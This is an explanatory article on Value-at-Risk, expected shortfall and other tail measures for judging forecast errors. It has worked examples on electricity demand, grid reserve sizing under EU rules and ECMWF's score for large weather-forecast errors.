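# Value-at-Risk and other tail measures for judging forecast errors

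## Forecast errors and the numbers that describe their tail

Forecasting models predict quantities such as tomorrow's electricity demand, next quarter's inflation, or a shop's December sales. Their forecasts are almost never exactly right, and the usual way to judge a model is to average the sizes of its errors over a test period. That average mostly describes ordinary days, but grid operators keep spare power stations ready, and shops hold safety stock, for the rare days when the forecast is badly wrong. Statisticians have separate measures for these large errors, the best known of which is Value-at-Risk (VaR). Banks developed it for trading losses, but the calculation works equally well on forecast errors.

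The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If demand comes in at 105 megawatts against a forecast of 100, the error is +5, an under-forecast. A negative error is an over-forecast, and the absolute error is the size of the error without its sign. Conventions differ, so comparing two sources requires checking the sign first. For example, *Expert Group Report on Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2019) defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome. The error distribution records how often errors of each size occur, and a histogram is the simplest way to plot it. A quantile is a cut point in a distribution. At least 90% of the values lie at or below the 90% quantile, and the median is the 50% quantile. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond a high quantile.

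### Nine measures on one list

Take twenty invented daily errors, in megawatts, running from the worst over-forecast to the worst under-forecast:

−9, −7, −6, −5, −4, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 12, 26

In the table, n is the number of errors, e is a signed error, a is its absolute size, and Σ is a sum over the list of errors. The stated share, p, is 90% in the three rows that need one. The mean of the signed errors is m, and their standard deviation, s, is the square root of the mean squared deviation from m.

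| Measure | What it is | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | average size of the errors | Σa / n | 5.3 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | square root of the mean squared error | √(Σe² / n) | 7.6 |
| Error VaR, 90% | smallest size that at least 90% of the errors do not exceed | smallest x with (number of a ≤ x) / n ≥ p | 9 |
| One-sided error VaR, 90% | the same quantile over the costly direction only, here under-forecasts | as above, using only errors with e > 0 | 12 |
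| Expected shortfall (ES), 90% | average of the worst 10% of errors | V + Σ max(a − V, 0) / ((1 − p)n), where V is the error VaR | 19 |
| Exceedance fraction above 10 | share of errors larger than a fixed size c | (number of a > c) / n | 10% |
| Maximum error | largest absolute error | max a | 26 |
| Skewness | how lopsided the distribution is | (Σ(e − m)³ / n) / s³ | 1.7 |
| Kurtosis | how far rare large deviations dominate | (Σ(e − m)⁴ / n) / s⁴ | 6.5 |

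The first two rows use every error. The absolute errors add up to 106, so the mean of the 20 is 5.3. The squared errors, which the RMSE averages before taking the root, add up to 1,162, and more than half of that (676) comes from the one day with an error of 26.

Error VaR is found by sorting the errors by size and counting up to the chosen percentage of them. The twenty errors here, once sorted, end 6, 6, 7, 9, 12, 26 megawatts. Ninety percent of twenty is eighteen, so the 90% error VaR is the eighteenth error, 9. The 95% error VaR is the nineteenth, 12. At 99% the count must reach 19.8, so the error VaR is the largest error, 26. Software often interpolates between neighbouring values instead of picking one, and a common default rule gives 23.3 for the same 99% quantile. The exceedance fraction starts with a fixed size and is the share of errors larger than it. Two of the twenty errors are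 larger than 10 megawatts, so the exceedance fraction at that size is 10%.

The worst 10% of the list is two errors, 12 and 26, and their average is the expected shortfall of 19. The formula gives the same result by starting at the error VaR of 9 and adding the average overshoot, (3 + 17) / 2 = 10. Unlike the simple average, it also works when the worst share is not a whole number of errors. Many papers call expected shortfall conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR).

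The one-sided figure depends on which of two conventions is used. The first takes the 90% quantile of the errors on one side only. For the ten under-forecasts in the list, this is the ninth smallest, 12, and for the ten over-forecasts it is 7. The second takes the 90% quantile of all twenty signed errors, which is only 6 because every over-forecast counts among the lower 90%. Both conventions are legitimate, but their figures for under-forecasts differ by a factor of two on the same data.

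Skewness and kurtosis have no unit. Multiplying every error by ten changes neither, so they describe the shape of the distribution, not the size of the errors. A normal distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3. Some software subtracts the 3 and reports "excess kurtosis", which would be 3.5 for this list. The fourth power makes kurtosis extremely sensitive to the largest values. In this list, the error of 26 alone accounts for 92% of the sum in the formula.

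### From trading losses to forecast errors

VaR grew out of rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, which *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) traces to the New York Stock Exchange in 1922. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission used a crude form of VaR, setting capital charges meant to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a firm might take over 30 days. JP Morgan built a firm-wide system in the late 1980s, and from 1990 its VaR figures went into a report for the bank's daily 4:15 PM treasury meeting. In October 1994 the bank made the method and its data freely available under the name RiskMetrics. Holton judges that this was not a technical breakthrough, but it made VaR widely known. From 1998 international banking rules let banks set capital with their own VaR models, at 99% confidence over ten days, though regulators have since moved towards expected shortfall.

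VaR can be calculated for forecast errors as well as for financial losses. A bank's 99% VaR is a loss that it should exceed on about one day in a hundred, and a model's 99% error VaR is an error that it exceeds on about one occasion in a hundred. Banks look only at the loss tail because an unexpectedly large gain does them no harm, but forecast errors can do damage in both directions. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) applies this two-sided approach to power grids, using the error in net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. A positive error calls for extra generation and a negative one for capacity to turn generation down, so the paper calculates the two reserves separately. It uses a quantile to control how often a reserve falls short and a measure based on CVaR to cover how large the shortfall is.

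A related approach measures the consequences of forecast errors rather than the errors themselves. *Risk-Aware Objective-Based Forecasting in Inertia Management* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) computes VaR and CVaR on the operating cost that results from a forecast. A larger error need not cost more. In the paper's illustration, an error of 2.5% in one direction costs more than an error of 5% in the other. Error VaR does not capture this difference unless the analyst treats the two directions separately, and even then it assumes only that a larger error is worse.

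The overlap in names is more confusing. Much of the literature on "VaR" and "forecasting" is about forecasting an asset's VaR. A risk model forecasts the loss that a portfolio should exceed on, say, 1% of days, and somebody then has to judge that forecast. *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024) counts a violation whenever the actual return falls below the VaR forecast. Over 1,000 days a 1% VaR should see about ten violations, so twenty would mean that the model understates the risk. Very few violations are not a good sign either, because a model can avoid them by forecasting absurdly large losses, which ties up capital. For that reason *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) adds MAE and RMSE to the count of violations. *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns* (2026) also reports the MAE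 of its VaR forecasts, which in one setting was 0.244 at the 5% level and 0.385 at the 1% level. These are average errors of VaR forecasts, whereas error VaR is the VaR of a model's errors, whatever the model forecasts.

### Which errors go into the list

All nine measures depend on which errors are included. One fairly easy choice is to use errors on data that the model has not seen, because errors from fitting the model to past data are a poor guide to them. Makridakis and Winkler (1989) compared the two distributions in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors* and found large and varied differences.

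Deciding which errors to pool is harder. Suppose a chain has 100 shops and forecasts sales at each for 100 days. That makes 10,000 errors, and the worst 1% is 100 of them. Those 100 could all come from one shop, where the model failed every day, or from one day, perhaps during a snowstorm, when it failed at every shop. The 99% error VaR can be the same in both cases, even though the first problem is confined to one shop and the second affects the chain's whole supply line.

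For a single series, the 99% error VaR is the error exceeded about 1% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so hourly demand forecasts exceed it in about 88 of them, whether scattered or all in the same heatwave. When the errors come from many series, the measure instead shows how large they are on the hardest series. Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019), in *Tales from tails*, ran eleven forecasting methods on the 3,003 mostly business and economic series of the M3 forecasting competition. Because the series had different units, they used a percentage error, which they averaged over each series' forecast horizon (18 months for monthly series, two years for quarterly and six for yearly ones) before looking at the distribution. For ETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, half the series had an error below 7.8%, a tenth had one above 31%, and about thirty had one above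 the 99% quantile of 64.6%. This quantile doesn't show the chance of a bad month or year, because averaging over the horizon smooths those out.

Pooling errors across forecast horizons raises a similar problem. Vávra (2018), in *Assessing Distributional Properties of Forecast Errors*, studied survey forecasts of GDP growth and inflation in the G7 countries, made one to six quarters ahead, with 84 errors at each horizon. Pooling the horizons would give 504 errors per country and variable, but errors usually grow with the horizon, so the long-range forecasts would fill most of the tail, and one recession would be counted six times. A user of next-quarter forecasts would learn little from that tail. Vávra analysed the horizons separately, and also found that errors persist more strongly from one quarter to the next as the horizon lengthens.

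An analyst can instead pool fewer errors. Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues build the distribution for a given hour from past errors made under similar conditions, for instance when the forecast level was close to the current one. Möhrlen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for wind farms, using only the occasions when forecast power was within two percentage points of 70%. An analyst can also leave out older errors. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which uses Texas grid data for 2022–2025, notes that the distribution of net-load deviations shifts as the power system and forecasting practices change, so old errors may not represent current conditions. Each restriction makes the quantile more relevant to the decision but leaves fewer errors to compute it from.

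### Real errors are often not normal

If errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, most of these measures would be redundant. The 99% error VaR would always be 2.58 times the RMSE, the 99% expected shortfall 2.89 times, and the MAE 0.80 times. The model with the lower RMSE would also have the thinner tail.

Vávra tested this on the G7 forecasts. Seven countries and six horizons gave 42 sets of errors for each variable, and the test rejected normality at the 10% level in 22 of the sets for GDP and 11 for inflation. Vávra attributes this mainly to heavy tails, in which the chance of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Vávra also concludes that symmetry is a reasonable assumption, since the symmetry test rejected it in only two sets for GDP and four for inflation. But in Vávra's simulations with 100 observations and strong persistence, that test detected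 clearly lopsided distributions only 19% to 35% of the time. The errors may be symmetric, but failing to reject symmetry with 84 persistent observations is weak evidence that they are.

Wind power forecast errors can be expected to be asymmetric for a physical reason. Output cannot drop below zero, so when the forecast is close to zero, output can be far above it but never far below. The opposite holds near a wind farm's full capacity, but forecasts that high are less frequent. Möhrlen and colleagues report that the errors are often positively skewed. Their guide defines the error as forecast minus observation, but their explanation for the skew only works for observation minus forecast, which means that the long tail consists of under-forecasts.

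## The case for average error, and what an average leaves open

Most comparisons of forecasting models still rest on average error, even though errors are often not normally distributed. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, sort the public benchmarks of the past fifteen years into four generations, from the M3 competition to a recent collection called fev-bench. They conclude that all four measure average error on some set of data, and they want the field to change its approach because users need to know when a model fails and how badly. But there is a serious argument for averages, based on the consequences of errors.

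### Average loss is expected cost

A loss function assigns a loss to every error. Suppose a shop loses €3 for each unit by which its daily forecast is wrong, in either direction. Its yearly loss is then 365 × €3 × MAE, whatever the shape of the error distribution, because one error of 100 units costs as much as a hundred errors of one unit. A model with an MAE of 8 saves the shop €2,190 a year compared with a model with an MAE of 10, even if its worst errors are larger. The sum already includes the rare large errors, each counted as often as it occurs. If the shop rejected the better model because of its high 99% error VaR, it would lose €2,190 a year.

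The same reasoning works for any loss function. For example, if cost grows with the square of the error, the mean squared error is proportional to expected cost. The main condition is that the loss function describes the actual cost. If an error of 100 units could bankrupt the shop, it costs more than €300, and the loss function should reflect this.

Electricity suppliers have reason to expect the cost of a forecast error to rise roughly with its square. *Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance* (Koponen, Ikäheimo and colleagues, 2020) explains that a supplier pays for the imbalance of its whole portfolio, of which any single forecast is only one part. When errors are independent, their variances add. If the rest of the portfolio has an error with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts, adding a forecast error with a standard deviation of 1 raises the total to √10, or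 3.16. Adding one with a standard deviation of 2 raises it to √13, or 3.61, so doubling the added error makes the increase almost four times as large. Koponen and colleagues simulated 200 error sequences over four years of Finnish imbalance prices and found that the mean cost did rise this way. They take this as support for RMSE over measures based on absolute error.

The individual sequences varied enormously, though, because most of the four-year cost came from errors made during a few price peaks. An error of 5 megawatts may cost almost nothing one evening and a great deal the next. MAE, RMSE and error VaR do not capture this difference, because they use only the size of the error.

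Judging forecasts without a loss function is also surprisingly hard. Diebold (2014), in *point forecast accuracy evaluation*, describes an attempt with Minchul Shin to use the whole error distribution instead. A perfect model's errors are all zero, so their cumulative distribution jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Diebold and Shin measured how far a real model's distribution lies from that step. The simplest distance is the area between the two curves, and this area equals the expected absolute error. Diebold concluded that they "hadn't escaped" expected loss, and that absolute error should perhaps be their default.

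### How quickly an average settles

A mean uses every error, so a thousand forecasts provide a thousand values for the MAE. Only about ten of those errors exceed the 99% error VaR, and a comparison of tails depends on those ten. As the subtitle of *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) puts it, "the number of exceedances is the sample size". With 1,000 independent normal errors, the standard error is about 2.4% of the estimate for the MAE and 4.5% for the mean squared error.

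Averages also come with a standard significance test, the Diebold–Mariano test. It starts from the difference in loss between two models on each occasion and computes

DM = √T × d̄ / s

where T is the number of forecasts, d̄ is the mean difference, and s is an estimate of the standard deviation of the differences that allows for correlation over time. If the models are equally good, the result should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Suppose that one model costs €2 a day less on average and that s is €20. After 100 days the statistic is 1.0, which could easily be luck, but after 1,000 days it is 3.2. The user can choose any loss, including one that penalises under-forecasts more than over-forecasts.

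Both advantages shrink when the tail is heavy. For independent errors centred on zero, the standard error of the mean squared error, as a share of its value, is √((K − 1)/n), where K is the kurtosis. With 1,000 errors, a kurtosis of 3 gives the 4.5% above, but a kurtosis of 50 gives 22%. So if a model has rare large failures, it can take a very large number of forecasts to estimate its mean squared error precisely.

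*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) examines a more specific weakness of the significance test, which is that it assumes the loss differences have a finite variance. In many financial series the chance of exceeding a size x falls roughly as x to the power −κ, where κ is the tail index, and the variance is infinite if κ is below 2. Squaring the errors halves the index, so errors with an index of 3 have a finite variance but their squares, with an index of 1.5, have an infinite one.

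Frederiksen and colleagues simulated loss differences with a true mean of zero, so a test at the 5% level should find a winner in 5% of cases. When the differences were symmetric, the rate was a tolerable 3% to 8%. When they were strongly lopsided, it was about 18% for a tail index of 1.5 and 71% for an index of 1.1, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 observations hardly helped. This matters because one would expect lopsided differences if one model occasionally fails badly and the other doesn't. They propose taking the critical values from shorter stretches of the same data instead of from the normal distribution. At an index of 1.5, this lowered the rate to 8% with 1,000 observations and 5% with 100,000, but at 1.1 it was still 15% even in the largest sample.

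They also compared ten ways of forecasting the VaR of the won–dollar exchange rate over 6,333 days. Under the standard test, one of the more elaborate models would have been judged better than all nine rivals. With the corrected test, they could not show that even simple rolling-window forecasts were worse. Exchange rates are an extreme case. A wind farm's forecast errors can't exceed its capacity, so their variance is finite and the standard test works in a long enough sample, though the length needed still depends on the tail.

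Some researchers replace the mean when it is unstable. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark that gives forecasting models corrupted data, ranks them by the median increase in error because a handful of extreme configurations dominated the mean. The median makes the ranking steadier but leaves out the worst failures. The benchmark therefore separately labels any case in which the corrupted data raise the error at least tenfold as a catastrophic failure.

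### When large errors cost more

Large errors do disproportionate damage, which is the obvious objection to averages. Someone who favours averages can accept this and change the loss function. Squared error already gives large errors more weight, since an error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. If that is still too little weight, or if under-forecasts are worse than over-forecasts, the analyst can build a loss function from the damage that errors actually do.

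Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021), in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, did this for electricity demand. They took a standard test grid with six generators and three batteries, and simulated 10,000 wrong forecasts for each hour of the day, up to 10% above or below the true demand. For each forecast, they scheduled the generators as if it were correct, then adjusted the schedule to the real demand, cutting off some customers if necessary. The cost of the error is the total cost after this adjustment minus the cost with a perfect forecast. They fitted a curve to the simulated costs for each hour, made of straight pieces with rounded corners so that ordinary training methods could use it. They then trained a regression model and a neural network on three years of demand data, once with squared error and once with the fitted curves as the loss, and tested them on a fourth year.

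When the neural network was trained with squared error, its mistakes added an average of 22.3% to the cost of running the grid. Training it with the hourly cost curves lowered this to 19.2%, a reduction of 13.7%. The regression model's extra cost fell by 10.2%. Both models became slightly less accurate by the usual measure, with the network's average percentage error rising from 5.36% to 5.49%. They also over-forecast more often, because under-forecasts were more expensive in the simulation. Simpler loss functions helped much less. A single curve for the whole day reduced the network's extra cost by only 2.8%, and a straight line on each side of zero reduced it by 1.7%, so making the loss lopsided wasn't enough. Most of the benefit came from accounting for the time of day, since the same error is cheap in the morning, when the batteries are full, and expensive in the late afternoon.

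The logic is sound, but the costs come from a simulation that only covers errors up to 10%. The average real error was above 5%, so some errors probably exceeded 10%, and for those the fitted curve just extends its last straight segment. The cost is therefore least certain for the largest errors, which are the reason for wanting a steeper loss function.

In many organisations nobody knows the cost curve. Koponen and colleagues note that it is often infeasible to calculate what a forecast is worth, and that its value differs between users. For example, a grid operator cares most about the expected maximum error, not the mean. One partial solution is to compare models under many loss functions. Barendse and Patton (2022) developed tests of whether one forecast beats another across a range of values for the parameter that sets the shape of the loss. If one model wins throughout the range, an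 organisation can choose it without knowing the exact cost curve.

A plain average may also be a good enough substitute. Koponen and colleagues simulated 500 Finnish households that used demand forecasts to run a home battery, and checked how well different error measures predicted the savings. Predictions based on MAE and RMSE typically missed the savings by 1.62 and 1.63 percentage points. The average error in the monthly peaks, which uses only twelve hours a year, was barely worse at 1.70. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation varied forecast quality by multiplying all of a household's errors by the same factor. All the measures then rise and fall together for that household, so the study had little chance of finding a difference between them.

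Despite their criticism, Zhao and colleagues would also keep averages. They propose constructing defined scenarios, such as a demand surge of a given strength combined with failing sensors, and reporting the average loss in each. Their main example is Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021 and brought record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages at the same time. Demand models with low test errors failed during the storm. Neither an average nor a tail measure calculated from ordinary test data could have warned of this.

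### What an average allows

If the cost curve is unknown and the only figure available is an MAE, it says something about the tail, but not much. Picture a graph with error size on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the share of errors larger than that size. The curve starts near 100% and falls towards zero, and the area under it is the MAE. At every size below the 99% error VaR, more than 1% of errors are larger, so a rectangle 1% high and as wide as the error VaR fits under the curve. Its area can't exceed the MAE:

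0.01 × VaR ≤ MAE, so VaR ≤ 100 × MAE

This is Markov's inequality. Errors can come close to the limit: if slightly more than 1% of them are equally large and the rest are zero, the error VaR is almost 100 times the MAE. The same argument with squared errors gives 0.01 × VaR² ≤ RMSE², so the error VaR is at most 10 times the RMSE. For another share p, the two limits are MAE / (1 − p) and RMSE / √(1 − p).

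The limits on the maximum error are looser still. In a test sample of n errors, the maximum can be as large as n times the MAE or √n times the RMSE. For a year of hourly forecasts, those limits are 8,760 times the MAE and about 94 times the RMSE.

### Three models with the same MAE

Distributions much less extreme than these worst-case limits can also have the same averages but very different tails. The following example uses three invented models, with errors in megawatts. Model A has normal errors. Model B has an absolute error of 0.5 in 98% of cases and 25.5 in the other 2%. Model C has an absolute error of 0.752 in 99.5% of cases and 50.37 in the other 0.5%. In all three, over-forecasts and under-forecasts of any given size are equally common.

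| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RMSE | 1.25 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Median absolute error | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Error VaR, 99% | 3.2 | 25.5 | 0.75 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | 3.6 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Exceedance fraction above 10 | practically 0 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Maximum error | no fixed limit | 25.5 | 50.4 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 48 | 183 |

The MAE is the same for all three models. The RMSE separates A from B and C. An analyst who has both figures can see that something is wrong with B and C, because their RMSE is 3.64 times their MAE instead of the 1.25 times that normal errors would give. But the RMSE can't separate B from C, because the rare failures account for more than 95% of the squared error in both, and B's more frequent failures contribute almost exactly as much as C's larger ones.

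The 99% error VaR differs sharply between the models, but it could mislead. C's VaR is lower than A's because C's failures make up only 0.5% of cases and so lie entirely beyond the quantile. Expected shortfall does include those failures. C's worst 1% is half failures of 50.37 and half ordinary errors of 0.752, which average 25.6, while B's worst 1% consists only of errors of 25.5. These averages are nearly equal, so expected shortfall can't distinguish a fairly common failure from a rarer one twice the size. The maximum error can, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. Kurtosis is also much higher for C, but it doesn't show how many megawatts to keep in reserve.

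Knowing both the MAE and the RMSE narrows the range of possible 99% error VaRs only a little. B's and C's absolute errors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(3.64² − 1²), or 3.5. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then puts the VaR between 1 − 3.5 × √(0.01/0.99) and 1 + 3.5 × √(0.99/0.01), or 0.65 and 35.8. C's VaR is close to the bottom of that range and B's is well towards the top.

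Which of the two is better depends on what errors cost. If a grid operator keeps 20 megawatts in reserve and any larger error, in either direction, costs €10,000, B costs an average of €200 per forecast and C costs €50. With 30 megawatts in reserve, B costs nothing and C still costs €50. Each figure is the average of a loss that is €10,000 when the error exceeds the reserve and zero otherwise. The exceedance fraction is the same average with a loss of 1 instead of €10,000. So an operator who knows the reserve and the cost of exceeding it can choose correctly using only an average. MAE and RMSE fail here because neither uses the operator's loss function.

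### Electricity forecasts a month ahead

A study of electricity demand found a model similar to model C. In *Temporal Variational Implicit Neural Representations*, Koyuncu, DeVries and colleagues (2025) tested a new neural network on 321 hourly series, forecasting between 96 and 720 hours ahead. Between the 336-hour and 720-hour forecasts, the mean squared error rose from 0.54 to 9.5 in normalised units, while the MAE rose only from 0.44 to 0.54. Histograms of the absolute errors at each horizon showed that the median error was fairly steady, but the upper tail grew heavier with the horizon. At 720 hours, a few extreme errors dominated the squared error.

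The two averages allow a rough estimate of how extreme these errors were. If the ordinary errors stayed about the same size, the extreme ones account for the whole increase in both figures, about 9.0 in the mean squared error and 0.093 in the MAE. Dividing 9.0 by 0.093 gives a typical extreme error of nearly 100 units, which would have to occur in about one forecast in a thousand. The MAE figures vary by more than 0.093, so the true numbers could be quite different. But if the estimate is roughly right, a 99% error VaR would have missed these errors.

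Two older methods in the same comparison had similar jumps, from 1.3 to 9.4 and from 0.8 to 10.2. Since the three methods work differently, the cause is probably in the data, perhaps a few series that changed abruptly. The jump also made squared error a poor guide to which method was better on ordinary hours. At 720 hours, one of the older methods had an MAE of 0.97, nearly twice that of the other two, but its mean squared error was only 7% to 8% higher.

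## The case for a high quantile of the errors

People who must hold a margin against forecast errors usually begin with how often they can accept running out. If an operator can accept running out of reserve in one hour in a thousand, the reserve it needs is the error that only one hour in a thousand exceeds. This is the 99.9% error VaR, and it gives the size of the reserve directly in megawatts. An MAE of 5 megawatts is little help in choosing that size. Once the reserve is set, at 20 megawatts for example, the operator can compare two forecasting models by an average, such as the average cost of running short.

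An operator can also use the same number to rank models. If one model's 99.9% error VaR is 800 megawatts and another's is 1,000, choosing the first reduces the reserve needed by 200 megawatts in every hour of the year, whatever the two models' MAEs are.

### How a grid operator sizes its reserve

The calculation starts with a record of past errors. EU rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) require grid operators in continental Europe and the Nordic countries to use a record that covers at least one full year and ends no more than six months before the calculation. The record must contain imbalances, or gaps between generation and consumption, so it includes power station failures as well as forecast errors.

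It is easy to take the quantile of the wrong series. In June 2026 ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, updated its method for checking reserves across whole regions. ACER's *Methodology for the regional sizing of reserve capacity* (2026) defined the input in terms of the control error. The control error is what remains after the reserves have acted, so its quantile would be much too small. A month later, ACER's *Corrigendum of 20 July 2026 to Annex I, Ia, II and IIa* (2026) replaced the control error with the imbalance.

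Next the operator chooses a direction of error and a coverage level. Each direction has its own reserve, which EU rules require to cover the imbalances in that direction at least 99% of the time. Dowell, Hawker and colleagues, in *A Review of Probabilistic Methods for Defining Reserve Requirements* (2016), cite a stricter example from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, in which the reserve is enough for 99.9% of hours. A target set as a percentage of all hours corresponds to a quantile of all the signed errors. Taking the quantile of only the under-forecasts would be more cautious. If they make up half the hours, their 99.9% quantile leaves a shortfall in only 0.05% of all hours.

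An analyst can find the quantile by sorting the year's hourly errors. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.1% of them is 8.76, so at most eight hours may exceed the reserve. This makes the 99.9% figure the ninth-largest under-forecast of the year. Some analysts instead estimate the standard deviation and multiply it by the factor for a normal distribution, which is 3.09 at this level. Dowell and colleagues describe a case study that treated wind forecast errors this way, and the resulting reserve left more shortfalls than was acceptable.

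However, a single quantile for the whole year hides differences between hours. Dowell and colleagues point out that past errors measure only "average" uncertainty, while some weather is much harder to forecast than other weather. Suppose that half of all hours are calm, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 50 megawatts, and half are windy, with a standard deviation of 150. The 95% quantile of all the errors is about 192 megawatts. Errors almost never exceed this in calm hours, but they do so in 10% of windy hours. If the operator calculates a separate quantile for each kind of hour, it holds 82 megawatts of reserve in calm hours and 247 in windy ones. The risk is then 5% in both, and the average reserve falls by a seventh, to 164 megawatts.

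In 2016, operators did some of this grouping by season. The Texas operator used errors from the previous 30 days and the same month a year earlier, with an adjustment for new wind farms. Portugal's operator went further and installed a tool that takes the spread of possible errors from a probabilistic forecast for the specific day.

The last step is to check coverage, the share of hours in which the reserve was large enough, using hours that played no part in setting the reserve. This should also be done separately for each group, because the single reserve of 192 megawatts has exactly the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage in both kinds of weather.

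### The New York study

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues followed all these steps for New York in August 2026. They used a simulated year of hourly demand, wind and solar output for the state's eleven zones and the whole system, based on 2019 weather and a high share of renewables. They split the year at random 100 times, each time using 255 days to set the reserves and the other 110 to check them. They aimed to cover 90% of errors, leaving 5% on each side, so the upward reserve was the 95% quantile of the net-load error and the downward reserve came from the 5% quantile.

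Grouping the hours by the condition most closely related to the errors, such as the forecast level or how fast the forecast was changing, required less reserve than pooling all the hours. Every version reached 90% coverage on average. Choosing the condition with a measure that detects curved relationships required less reserve than choosing it by ordinary correlation. Whether the groups were formed by fixed ranges, equal numbers of hours or nearest neighbours made no meaningful difference.

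They also compared their method with a fixed reserve for the whole year and with a reserve that assumes normally distributed errors. All three generally met or exceeded the target, though their method fell slightly short in zones H and I. Their method also used less reserve than the fixed approach, which supports grouping and is consistent with the calm-and-windy example.

The evidence is weaker for the levels that grid operators use. A test set of 110 days has 2,640 hours, and at 99.9% the error should exceed the reserve in only about three of them, so the same experiment could hardly check that level. Random splitting also puts test days between training days from the same year. An operator has to set next month's reserve from past data, and coverage could be worse if conditions have changed.

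The study also looked at 14 July, the most uncertain day of the simulated year. Upward reserves based on that day's probabilistic forecasts were smaller than those based on past errors. The forecast-based downward reserves were smaller for the first eight hours and larger afterwards, when too much generation became more likely. This is only one day, but it illustrates Dowell and colleagues' point that reserves based on past errors can be too large at one hour and too small at another.

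### Fixing the size and counting the errors

Sometimes the margin is already fixed. An operator with 900 megawatts of reserve and no way to buy more will want to know how often errors exceed 900. This exceedance fraction contains the same information as error VaR, but starts from the margin instead of the percentage. The 99% error VaR is at most 900 megawatts exactly when at most 1% of errors are larger than 900.

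A fixed size is also convenient for following a model over many years, because "large" keeps the same meaning. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses it for this purpose. Its staff members Haiden, Ben Bouallegue and Janousek explain in *Fraction of large forecast errors in global NWP* (2019) that weather centres commonly measure progress by average scores, but that for some users the frequency of large errors is "equally, if not more, relevant".

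ECMWF's main forecast is an ensemble, a set of about fifty forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. The error of an ensemble needs a slightly different definition, and ECMWF uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the share of the ensemble at or below temperature x, and O(x) is 0 below the observed temperature and 1 at or above it. If all the forecasts agree, the CRPS is the absolute error. For example, if they all predict −10 °C and the observed temperature is 0 °C, the CRPS is 10 kelvin (K), which equals a difference of 10 °C. If half predict −10 °C and half predict 0 °C, with the same observed temperature, F is 0.5 between those two temperatures and the CRPS is 0.5² × 10, or 2.5 K. A large CRPS therefore means that the forecast was wrong and fairly confident.

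ECMWF added a headline score that measures the share of temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5 K. *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*, by Haiden, Richardson and colleagues, describes the score, which covers forecasts five days ahead for two metres above the ground, at weather stations more than 30° from the equator. In the ten years before ECMWF introduced it, the annual share fell from 6–7% to about 5%. Many of the large errors occurred when cold, stable air lay near the ground. The temperature there is very sensitive to cloud, wind and snow cover, so a small mistake in any of these can produce a large error.

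The share has kept falling, and *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 3%, down from about 7% twenty years earlier. Winter values are still about twice the summer ones, but the gap is narrowing. A similar score for wind speed, with a threshold of 4 metres per second, has fallen from a little under 4% to 3% in recent years.

Part of the improvement came from individual upgrades to the forecasting model. ECMWF's advisory committee credited Cycle 48r1, which doubled the ensemble's horizontal resolution, with some reduction in large temperature and wind errors. Cycle 49r1 followed in November 2024 and cut the number of these large errors by about 10% in the northern extratropics, according to Haiden and Chevallier in *Forecast performance 2025*. That is equivalent to a fall from 3.3% of forecasts to 3.0%.

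Cycle 49r1 made two changes that probably mattered here. It added two-metre temperature readings from weather stations to the starting conditions and widened the spread of the ensemble near the ground. Wider spread makes the ensemble less confident, which can lower the CRPS of a bad forecast without moving the forecast closer to the truth. For wind, ECMWF found that the extra spread sometimes produced rather extreme scenarios, and it will probably reduce the spread somewhat.

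In *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, Haiden (2026) did not expect the next upgrade, Cycle 50r1 of May 2026, to change temperature forecasts much. The larger gain now comes from AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learning model, whose ensemble went into operation in July 2025. In winter it typically makes 10–20% fewer large temperature errors than the physics-based ensemble, and occasionally 50% fewer, though it is not always better in Europe.

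Because the score uses the same 5 K threshold everywhere, the share of large errors is likely to depend heavily on cold continental winters. Haiden compared the single main forecast at one location in Siberia and one in the US Midwest. The five-day RMSE was 4.74 K in Siberia and 2.74 K in the Midwest, and some of the Siberian winter errors were very large. A user elsewhere would need the share for their own region, and perhaps a different threshold.

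### Who chooses the level?

Critics of quantiles can fairly ask why the level should be 99% instead of 98% or 99.9%. There is no obvious answer in European practice. The table below converts several levels into hours per year. The regional figures are from ACER's 2026 method, which applies the same level in both directions.

| Where | Level | Time beyond the reserve, per direction |
|---|---|---|
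| EU minimum for a single area | 99% | 88 hours |
| Nordic region | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Great Britain, as of 2016 | all but one day a year | 24 hours |
| Baltic region | 99.9% | 9 hours |
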